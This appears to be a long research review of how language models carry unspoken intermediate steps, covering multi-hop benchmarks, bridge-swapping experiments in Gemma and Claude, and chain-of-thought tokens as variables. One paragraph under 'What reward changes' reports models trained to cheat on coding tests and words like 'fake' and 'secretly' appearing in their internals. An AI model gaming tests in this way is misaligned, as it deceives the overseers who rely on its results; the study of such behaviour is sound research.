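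How much shortcuts can inflate such scores depends on the questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in MQuAKE, a benchmark with up to four hops, by whether a model could recall every fact involved. Their counts imply that when Llama 3 8B could recall all the facts, it answered 59% of two-hop questions correctly, and 41% at both three and four hops.

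*ImplicitHop* (2026) describes a comparable test on much larger models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning switched off. On chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, they scored 37–64% at two hops and at most 12% at four or more, although they could recall every fact. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is unlikely to reason three times as well as these models at four hops. More likely, MQuAKE has more questions that a model can answer by association.

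The same three models did far better when the prompt supplied the facts. The chains used invented names and were hidden among 16 decoy chains with the same relations. All three models scored at least 94% on chains of up to three hops, but at six hops Kimi scored 29% and the other two scored at chance. When the chains used real names, the models could draw on both the prompt and memory, and accuracy at six hops was 36–71%. Recalling facts from memory in the right order therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

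Even when the prompt contains all the necessary information, the ability to answer two-step questions without written reasoning depends on the task. When the models had to name a node two links away in an abstract graph, they were right only 9–40% of the time, although they almost always named a direct neighbour correctly. Twelve other models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

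*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports pretraining experiments that suggest models learn this skill late. The prompts give the birth years of three people, say that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and ask for the birth year of one of these others. A model that guessed among the three years would be right a third of the time. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably do better. Neither rewording the prompts nor using several alternatives to the standard transformer design fixed the problem.

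*Think Fast* (2026) tested how much frontier models can do without a chain of thought. On its N-hop task, Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 50% at five and six hops. That score is normalised, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages above, but it suggests that the limit on hops without written reasoning has risen considerably since Claude Opus 4.

### Finding the bridge inside the network

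Activation patching can show that a model represents a bridge, the intermediate step in a two-step question, if replacing the bridge changes the answer to match the new bridge. Accuracy alone can't show this. The clearest case is in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), which examines Gemma-2-27B. The correct completion of the prompt "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," is Ottawa, because the examples pair each city with the capital of its country. The country is the bridge, and neither the examples nor the question mentions it.

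The researchers took a second prompt, "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa,", whose correct answer is Canada's calling code. They copied the output of certain attention heads from this run into a run on "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence,", where the correct answer is Rome. The model then strongly favoured Ottawa. The heads carried the country, and later layers turned it into a capital, following the pattern in the Florence prompt. If the heads had carried the second prompt's answer, copying their output would have pushed the model towards a calling code.

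Most of this effect came from one pair of heads in layer 24. In one set of these tests, which used universities and calling codes as the source, patching that pair put the new country's capital among the model's ten most likely answers at least 73% of the time and made it the most likely answer more than 40% of the time. Without the patch, the capital had typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma has a weaker, noisier form of the same mechanism and is much less accurate. Researchers have since swapped a bridge concept inside Claude in a similar way.

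With longer chains, the order in which entities appear is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to read entities from the internal vectors of GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The method copies a vector from one run into a placeholder in another prompt, so that the model describes the entity the vector represents. They applied it to questions that the model answered correctly and whose individual facts it could recall, and recorded the first layer at which each entity became readable.

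With two hops, the order was as expected. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at the position of the question's subject at around layer 4.6 on average, and the answer became readable at the last position at around layer 10. With four hops, the answer became readable at the last position at around layer 4.2, before the first of the three bridges, which became readable at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They argue that earlier studies missed it because most looked only at two-hop questions built from templates.

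The researchers propose that the whole question prompts the lower layers to recall many related entities at once, and attention in the upper layers then picks out the answer. A plausible final answer can therefore appear early. To test whether this early answer mattered, they replaced activations with those from a run in which noise had corrupted the subject. In GPT-J, doing this in the lower layers at the last few positions hurt the right answer more than doing it at the subject's position. In the stronger Llama 3 8B, the subject's position mattered much more.

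Inversion doesn't show that the network skips the bridges. Patchscopes can detect information that the network never uses later, and Liu and colleagues warn that its output from low layers is noisy, though the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 8B remained after their filtering. A shortcut would also produce an early answer, and MQuAKE seems to allow shortcuts. Liu and colleagues make this connection too, describing a shortcut as a case where the hunch determines the answer.

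### Why knowing both facts is not enough

When a model fails a two-hop question although it can recall both facts, the bridge may have formed too late, after the layers that hold the second fact. Pan and colleagues describe how Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which copies a vector from a higher layer into a lower one and reruns the computation from there. This gave the bridge another chance to reach those layers and corrected some of the errors.

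Lateness can't be the whole explanation, because Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the right order and their model still failed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts connecting 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions used only 95% of the facts. The model could recall the other 5% but had not been trained to combine them. The table gives the model's results on new two-hop questions.

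| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | perfect | 100% |
| never combined | practised | improves late in training | 97% |
| practised | never combined | near chance | 97% |
| never combined | never combined | near chance | 84% |

In the standard network, getting the right answer depended on the second fact. The bridge entity was usually in place by layer 5. As training went on, the network more often gave the right answer even when its vector for the bridge entity was replaced with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. So the network had learned a representation of each entity that did not depend on which fact the entity came from.

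The weakness was in the upper layers. When the network learns a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into an output, which a simple linear map could imitate. On a two-hop question, the upper layers must instead use the bridge to look up a second fact, and they had never done this for the 5% of facts outside the two-hop training set.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues built a looped network, in which the top four layers reuse the weights of the bottom four. The bridge then passes again through the layers that learned the facts. The table shows the effect. Looped networks trained on sentences based on Wikidata reached 74–79% accuracy when only the second fact had never been combined with another during training, and 62–66% when this was true of both facts.

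This likely explains the puzzle that Balesni and colleagues left open. In their fully invented chains, the second fact had never served as a second step, as in the bottom row of the table. In the mixed test, the second fact was natural, and pretraining had probably given the model practice in reaching it from other facts, as in the second row. If this explanation is right, the model should fail when a natural first fact is followed by an invented second one, even though it learned the first fact in pretraining. Their experiment did not test this case.

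### How many steps fit into one pass

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each step of a chain needs the previous step's result. If one lookup takes $c$ layers, a network with $L$ layers can do at most $L/c$ of them in a row. Adding token positions doesn't raise this limit, because attention can't read a result at a layer earlier than the one that computes it. So filler tokens can give a model room for more parallel work, but not for a longer chain within a pass.

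The order in which facts are stored across layers tightens the limit further. If each fact sits at one random depth, two facts are in a usable order half of the time, as Balesni and colleagues calculate. By the same reasoning, three are in order one time in six and four one time in 24, or $1/k!$ for $k$ hops. Networks probably store some facts more than once, which would raise these odds. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% on Greenblatt's three-hop questions, about twice the predicted one in six, so it must have extra copies, shortcuts, or both.

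Pan and colleagues also cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that no transformer of fixed depth can solve certain serial problems whose number of steps grows with the input. This limit matters little for a three-hop question, since a large model has plenty of layers for three steps, but it prevents a model from solving long chains unless the model writes down intermediate results.

### What this says about the six tests

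Replacing Italy with Canada inside Gemma changed its answer to Ottawa, Canada's capital, so this evidence meets the test of causal control of behaviour.

These experiments show very little about holding information over a delay. The model computes the bridge and uses it a few layers later in the same pass, with no other task in between. A bridge at an earlier position goes into the cache and so could last much longer, but none of these studies required a model to keep one while it worked on something else.

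The evidence on selectivity is partial. The 16 decoy chains test selective use, and the large models passed this test on questions of up to three hops, but they were selecting among facts in the prompt rather than bridges they had worked out. None of the questions tests selective storage, because none gives the model a reason to work out a bridge and then withhold it from later steps.

Accuracy falls on longer chains because the network runs out of layers, not because it reaches a capacity limit. A chain needs only one bridge at a time, and the network can ignore each one once it has the next. Testing capacity would require a question with several bridges that the model has to hold at the same time, such as which of four singers has the oldest mother.

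None of these experiments tests whether storage is learned from reward, because none varied the reward to see whether the model's use of the bridge changed. Practice in combining facts clearly matters, as Zhang and colleagues' trained network shows, but Pan and colleagues report that the training data needed to learn a chain of $k$ hops grows exponentially with $k$.

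## Swapping unspoken concepts inside Claude

In the Gemma experiment, researchers had to find the right attention heads before they could change one kind of bridge, a country. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a more general method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It can read many unspoken concepts from the middle layers and swap one for another. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

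### A lens for words the model could write

The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures the effect of small changes. Suppose someone nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final residual stream will then change slightly at that position and at every later one. A matrix of partial derivatives, a Jacobian, describes this change. The researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

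$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{\ell}}\right]$$

Here $x^{L}$ is the residual stream at or just before the end of the network. A model normally converts that final vector into a score for every token, using a fixed matrix $W_U$. The lens does the same to a vector from the middle of the network, after $J_\ell$ has translated it:

$$\text{lens}(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, x)\big)$$

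The norm rescales the vector as the model would, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation generally makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. The derivative is averaged over texts because the derivative for a single text also reflects what that text happened to do with a concept.

Older lenses do less well on unspoken steps. The logit lens skips the translation, which amounts to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, and its output is mostly noise in earlier layers. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it tends to jump to the answer. On a question whose answer was "red", by way of Mars, it showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". (The researchers number layers from 0 to 100 by depth, whatever the model's size.)

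Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a vector for one token, so every layer has a "spider" vector and an "ant" vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, and combinations of these vectors can reproduce any activation. The J-space therefore includes only the activations that a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can build with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variance. It is roughly the part of the activation that the model is poised to put into words.

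The lens gives readable, abstract content only between about layers 38 and 92. In later layers, it shows the token the model is about to write. In earlier layers, its output is noise, and Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether those layers hold no such content or the lens fails to read it.

### From spider to ant

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has an unstated bridge, the spider, which the lens shows in the middle layers. To exchange it for an ant, the researchers put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, measured how much of each the activation contained, and exchanged the two amounts:

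$$c = V^{+}x, \qquad x' = x + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the two amounts in $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. An activation with 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 6 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The lens selects directions by their average effect on what the model writes, so some effect on the output is expected. But if the vector had merely promoted the word "ant", the model would have written "ant". It instead wrote the number of an ant's legs, so a later computation must have used the swapped concept.

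On 50 two-hop prompts, the researchers replaced the bridge with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fitted the new bridge became the most likely answer on 54% of prompts for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" vector might have partly encoded "6", in which case the swap would have edited the answer directly. To check this, they compared swapping bridges with swapping answers. The bridge swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model used the bridge before it had the answer.

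They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. Without using the lens, they built a vector for each bridge by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, then subtracting the average for all concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, with 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping only the J-space part produced the new answer 61% of the time, about the same as swapping the lens vectors, while swapping only the remainder produced it 28% of the time. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space amounts at their original values, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space.

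Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match China. Across 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none at normal strength. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

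The method can also change the model's plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. This is close to the original 1960 sense of working memory, a goal kept in mind while carrying out a plan.

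These results meet the test of causal control of behaviour, and they cover more kinds of content than the Gemma result did. They show less about storage, because the researchers usually swapped the concept at every token position and across a range of layers. A swap that broad shows that the model needs the concept, but not where the model held it or for how long.

### 21, 42 and 49

In a multi-step arithmetic problem, each partial result affected Opus 4.5's answer only in the few layers where the next step used it. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model answered 49 without writing any steps. In the lens, 21 reached the top rank at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. When the researchers edited one layer at a time, changing the 21 altered the answer at around layer 71 but not much earlier or later, and changing the 42 altered it at around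 layer 79.

Further swaps in Sonnet 4.5 showed that later steps used these numbers. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The lens also showed "doubled", and replacing that with "tripled" gave 70 again, from 21 × 3 + 7.

Exchanging the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the network apparently did the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result into it. This is like a person holding a subtotal in mind without being aware of how they reached it.

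### What gets in

Selective storage requires some control over what enters. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the lens across a range of layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, in higher layers, "seven". Neither the fruit nor the arithmetic appeared in the copied sentence. Without such an instruction, the target almost never appeared in the lens.

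The control is loose, though. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept left it there about as often as just mentioning it did. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task reduced its presence well below that level.

Clearer evidence comes from information the model always has. To break lines in the right place, it must track how many characters are in the current line. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passages under different instructions, then swapped every count in the forties inside the model for the corresponding one in the sixties.

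| Instruction | Numbers in the lens | Output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | line break in about the right place | same line break |
| Give the length of the line | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | at more than 20 positions | F | S |

Across eleven passages, the count entered the J-space only when a question required the model to report it or compute with it. The last row matters most because the model never wrote a number there and needed the count only as an intermediate step.

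This is good evidence of selective storage if "storage" means entry into the J-space. The count remains elsewhere in the activations under every instruction, and the cache keeps whatever each position computed. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found what makes a concept enter the J-space. In the small transformer, by contrast, researchers could identify and change the keys that determined whether an item was retrievable.

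### Work that doesn't go through the J-space

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the positions of the question that followed. The model then said French when asked to name the passage's language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. This pattern held across eight passages, even though "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for every task.

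The stored item influences some tasks and not others, probably because the network has another representation of the language, outside the J-space, for routine prediction. An output gate is a less likely explanation, because the language of the passage is relevant to continuing it and a gate would have let it through. The result shows a division between flexible and practised work, but it doesn't settle whether the model meets the test of selective use.

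To see what depends on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to write, so that the test would disrupt reasoning more than writing. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from near perfect to near zero. Performance barely dropped on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and extracting answers from a text. On translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, it fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

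On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, removing the J-space hurt performance much more when the model answered immediately than when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers think the written steps carried information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold. Writing also gives the model more forward passes, so the result doesn't show that the words themselves made the difference, but it does suggest that text can replace part of what the J-space does.

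### How many concepts fit

Estimates of the J-space's capacity depend on whether one counts vectors or ideas. The researchers rebuilt activations by adding lens vectors until another one helped no more than a random direction would, which took a median of about 25 vectors. But several vectors can represent one idea. For example, after the model read only "shark", its lens output included "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean".

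They then had the model read lists of 80 words and counted how many of the words appeared among the lens's top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared, with only one or two in any single layer, and the number did not grow as the list went on. When all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read only a few words, so the lens was showing the category rather than 80 separate memories. A single colour word after a run of animals displaced most of the animals.

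Six is close to the usual human estimate of four, but the comparison is shaky because nobody asked the model to recall the lists. Words that left the J-space were still in the cache, where attention could access them. The experiment measured how much was active at once, while a test of limited capacity would measure whether performance falls as the model has to hold more.

Giving the model two tasks came closer to showing a capacity limit. While copying a sentence, it could hold two concepts at once, and they appeared at the same tokens about as often as a control comparison predicted (46% against 53%). A concept and an arithmetic problem rarely shared a token (9% against 29%). The arithmetic result reached the lens's top five on 95% of trials when it was the only hidden task, and on 72% when the model also had to hold a concept. Load therefore had an effect, but the researchers measured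 it in the lens and not in the model's answers, so the J-space passes the capacity test only in part.

### A neuroscientific reading

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, but Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Anthropic has released its code, and Neuronpedia lets anyone use the lens on open models. The Gemma experiment used a different method and independently supports the narrower claim that replacing an unspoken bridge redirects the answer.

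Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their basic lens covers only concepts with a single-token name. They partly solved this by building vectors from passages in which a given word came next. They used these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. A harder problem is that the lens lists concepts without showing how they relate. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which is the animal and which the count. Gated working memory depends on such roles, since the 1-2-AX task requires one stripe for the digit and another for the letter.

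In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the J-space with a theory they helped to develop. In that theory, many specialised brain processes work separately and without awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. The workspace depends on cells with long connections, which are most common in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. Dehaene and Naccache are hardly neutral critics, since Anthropic's researchers designed their experiments around this theory and the two call the result a landmark. But they list several differences between the J-space and the brain's workspace.

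One is how information enters. In the brain, they argue, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either triggers a sudden, widespread and lasting response about 250 milliseconds after it appears, or dies away. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown this all-or-none entry in Claude. Anthropic's team then tested for it by blending the input vectors of two country names and placing the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", using 16 pairs of names and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38 it settled near one country or the other, and the same blend could settle near different countries in different sentences. Activations outside the J-space also settled, slightly less sharply and slightly later, so the effect is not unique to the J-space.

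Dehaene and Naccache point out that 25 concepts would far exceed the three or four items that human working memory is usually estimated to hold. They suspect that many of the 25 are facets of one idea, and the later list experiments support this. They find it unclear whether the model's capacity limits resemble human ones.

Another difference, which they call key, is that a transformer largely lacks self-sustaining activity. Loops within the cortex and through the thalamus keep the contents of the brain's workspace active, whereas a transformer only reacts to input. But they note that successive layers carry out steps in order, as in the sum above, so depth could stand in for time. They also note that while the model keeps writing, each new token becomes input to the next pass, which creates a loop linking its present state to what it has written and will write.

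Gurnee and colleagues' second point bears on whether working memory corresponds to internal activations or the written chain of thought, because that loop runs partly through the text. They regard the loop as the model's only way to deliberate for longer than its number of layers allows.

Another experiment resembles a known function of the prefrontal cortex, holding back a ready response. The model read 63 sentences that each implied a concept without naming it. One implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the vector for the implied concept, such as "France", in the early part of the J-space's range hardly affected the model's ability to name it. But when the model had to avoid the implied answer, the removal made it give that answer about five times as often. The model seems to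 need the unspoken concept to avoid it, which Dehaene and Naccache liken to the role of the prefrontal cortex in humans and other primates.

### Holding a concept until it is needed

An experiment on implanted concepts directly tests transfer between positions. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. They then added a lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", at the positions of the user's message, and supplied the start of the reply, in which the model claimed to have detected something. In most trials the model named the right concept when the reply called for it, without having written it earlier in the reply.

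The reply's positions had received no such vector, so the model must have fetched the information from earlier positions through attention. The researchers identified the 1% of attention heads in the J-space's layers that were best at copying lens vectors between positions. Switching those heads off reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads caused no reduction. This is evidence that the model held the concept and, in a limited way, used it selectively, because the concept had no effect until the question required it. A weakness of this evidence is that the model had no other task to do in between.

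Dehaene and Naccache proposed a stricter test, modelled on conditioning experiments in which an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. When a second or two separates the stimuli, this learning seems to require awareness. Jack Lindsey, who led the Anthropic team, suggested a version for Claude in which any sequence that begins with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of distracting words in between. Removing the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent.

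This is the closest any of the Claude experiments comes to the delayed-response tasks used with monkeys, but Dehaene and Naccache describe the results as preliminary and give no numbers. Even if the results hold up, the J-space may carry "violin" through the distractors, or the model may need the J-space only at the end, to search the cache for the first word. Removing the J-space only at the distractors would distinguish these explanations. For now, holding over a delay has the weakest support here of the three storage tests.

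### Broadcasting and gating

Global workspace theory and the gating theory, PBWM, both give the prefrontal cortex a central role, and both describe a small selection of information that supports novel tasks while practised ones run without it. They differ mainly in that information entering a workspace becomes available to every process at once, whereas in PBWM storing an item and letting it influence processing are separate decisions. PBWM can also replace one item without disturbing another, while a workspace holds one main content until the next displaces it.

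The J-space behaves more like a workspace. The model can use a country placed there to answer questions about its capital, language and continent, and a change of topic clears most of the space's contents. Nobody has yet shown that the model can update one of several unrelated J-space items without disturbing the others.

If we apply the gating theory to Claude anyway, the J-space is best compared with the information the output gate has let through for current use, and the cache with the store that information comes from. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the J-space doesn't have to maintain anything from one token to the next, because attention can retrieve what earlier positions computed. They compare this arrangement with activity-silent memory in the brain. On this reading, the J-space's capacity limits how much the model can use at one position, while the amount it can store depends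 on the cache.

### What reward changes

The J-space exists and affects what the model does even in a base model, before any training with rewards. Learning to predict text is therefore enough to produce it. Later training changes what enters it. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the finished model partway through the user's message, and "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model at the same point.

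That later training mixes several methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reward. A series of models trained to cheat on coding tests comes closer to isolating it. The researchers counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens on 40 ordinary coding prompts. A baseline model showed almost none at the point they checked. After training on synthetic documents that described the cheating, without any reward, the model showed many. Training it in coding environments where cheating earned reward increased the count further, and later safety training reduced the count but didn't eliminate it.

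Reward can therefore shift the J-space's contents, but this does not show that Claude learns from reward what to store. The gating theory predicts that a system will learn to store the particular item that later brings reward, as PBWM learns to store the 1. The words in the cheating models describe a general disposition, and no experiment on Claude varied which intermediate result was worth keeping.

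## Intermediate results stored in the written chain of thought

Claude depended less on its J-space for grade-school maths when it wrote out its working, so text seems able to hold partial results that would otherwise have to stay in activations. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested this idea directly in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They propose that chain-of-thought tokens work like variables in a program, storing values that later steps read, so that changing a stored value changes the result.

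### Two tasks with known intermediate results

To edit an intermediate result, researchers must know which tokens hold it and what should follow from the new value. Zhu and colleagues chose two tasks in which both are clear.

In one example, the model computes 3773 × 6821 by long multiplication. It works out 3773 × 1, 3773 × 20, 3773 × 800 and 3773 × 6000 in turn. For each, it goes through 3773 digit by digit, writing down a digit and a carry each time, and then writes the partial product. It then adds the four partial products to get 25,735,633.

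In the other, the model gets a grid of numbers and has to find the largest sum along any path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The best sum at each cell depends on the cells above and to the left:

$$S_{ij} = \max(S_{i-1,j},\; S_{i,j-1}) + g_{ij}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the number in the cell. The chain of thought is the table of best sums. If the top two rows of a grid are 15, 5, 59 and 41, 61, 7, the model writes 15, 20, 79 and then 56, 117, 124.

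The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 problems of each size. Trained to answer immediately, the model began to struggle when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones, but it was almost always right when trained to write out the working first. The grid problems showed the same pattern, with immediate answers getting worse as the number of intermediate sums grew.

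### Keeping only the numbers

Zhu and colleagues then deleted every word from the multiplication text, including "Calculate", "digit", "carry" and "Result of". A line such as "7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1" shrank to the multiplication and the digits 4 and 1. Models trained on this nearly unreadable version did about as well as models trained on the full text, and sometimes better.

The words were therefore unnecessary for this task, at least for a model trained without them, but a model trained on the full text may still use them. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ordinary prose helped models recall common-sense knowledge, which long multiplication doesn't need.

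Next they changed the form of the stored results, replacing each digit-and-carry step with a single special token and a vector of zeros and ones. Ten entries gave the digit and ten gave the carry. In the grid task, fifty entries encoded a sum of up to five digits. One added layer turned this vector into an input for the network, and another predicted the next vector from the network's final state. Accuracy on multiplication was almost the same as with the full text, and slightly better when multiplying two five-digit numbers. On grids of four rows and five columns, accuracy dropped by 9%.

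These vectors held no more information than the digits they replaced, since a digit and a carry have only 100 combinations and the partial products stayed in the text as ordinary numbers. The experiment shows that the model can store a known value in another notation, but it provides little evidence about richer vectors that a model might feed back in place of words.

A model could also use a notation that misleads readers. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program could add 10 to each number it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back, and it would work equally well. A token can therefore be a working variable without having the value that a reader sees in it.

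### Editing a written value

For the main test, Zhu and colleagues took the chains of thought their trained model had written for four-by-four problems. In each, they replaced one number with a random number of the same length, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish. They counted a success when the model's output matched the result of using the new number in every later step.

To compute 8493 × 7, the model first multiplied 3 by 7 and wrote digit 1, carry 2. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the next step became 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the model gave the partial product as 59,471 instead of 59,451. The model could have recalculated the correct carry, since the problem was still in its context, but it used the written one.

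The table gives the outcomes for 9,999 edited multiplications.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The output followed the edit | 7,383 | 73.8% |
| The model took a shortcut past the edited value | 1,291 | 12.9% |
| It added the partial products wrongly | 767 | 7.7% |
| A partial product disagreed with the digits above it | 496 | 5.0% |
| A partial product did not reappear correctly in the sum | 6 | 0.1% |
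| Other errors | 56 | 0.6% |

About half of the failures were shortcuts, which usually occurred when the model was multiplying by 0 or 1. In one run, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was calculating 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave the partial product as 7,967,000. Multiplying by 1 repeats the number, so the model seems to have copied 7967 from the problem and ignored the digits it had written.

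The addition errors are harder to interpret, since a model can use an edited value and then add incorrectly. The model almost never made such errors without edits, so the edits may have caused them, perhaps because its training text never contained a wrong carry. The share of runs in which the model used the edited value could therefore be higher than 73.8%.

Edits to the grid task succeeded significantly more often, but success may have been easier on that task. Suppose the third row of the grid above begins 98, 60, 34, so that its best sums are 154, 214 and 248. Changing the 117 in the second row to 137 turns the 124 beside it into 144, but the 248 below stays the same because the best path to that cell goes through 154. If Zhu and colleagues compared only final answers, they would have counted such an edit as a success even if the model ignored it.

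The model had also learned one fixed procedure for each task. Edits to free-form reasoning are harder to interpret because a model can restate a value or check it again.

### Why writing adds serial steps

As with the two-hop questions, the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass. If each layer performs one step, a model with $L$ layers can perform at most $L$ steps per pass. Writing out intermediate results allows more steps because each new token starts another pass, in which the earlier result is available from the first layer. $T$ passes therefore allow up to $T \times L$ steps.

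In repeated squaring, for example, each step squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. Starting from 3, eight steps give 9, 81, 97, 16, 54, 88, 68 and 79. Suppose a network has four layers and each layer can do one step, which is a generous assumption.

| Pass | Number read | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 3 | 9 | 81 | 97 | 16 | 16, which is wrong |
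| With writing, pass 1 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 97 | 16 | 16, as a partial result |
| With writing, pass 2 | 16 | 54 | 88 | 68 | 79 | 79, which is right |

A network that has to answer in one pass runs out of layers halfway through the calculation. If it writes down the intermediate result, 16, it can read that number like any other input in a second pass. It could also write all eight results, which would probably be easier to learn but would take eight passes.

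Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call results held only in the cache "depth-frozen", because lower layers can't read them. The top layer's output never enters the cache, so later passes have to compute it again unless the model writes it down in some form.

The argument goes back to theoretical work on what transformers can compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, whose inputs can grow without limit. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems that a very shallow circuit of logic gates can solve, but with $T$ written steps they can reproduce any circuit of $T$ gates, whatever its depth.

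In the proof, the network computes one gate per pass. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, the small per-position network applies AND, OR or NOT, and the written token records the result. Li and colleagues say that writing the token back as input resets the depth of that result to zero.

A written chain of thought adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, because a shallow circuit can try every possible written sequence in parallel and keep the consistent one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports a similar pattern for logarithmic chains, but finds that chains whose length grows in proportion to the input give more power on sequential problems.

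Some of these results rest on conjectures that are widely believed but unproven. The results also describe what a network could do with the right weights, which training may never find. Li and colleagues therefore ran experiments. One task was to combine a sequence of reorderings of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than chance, and only the networks that wrote out the partial results solved it well.

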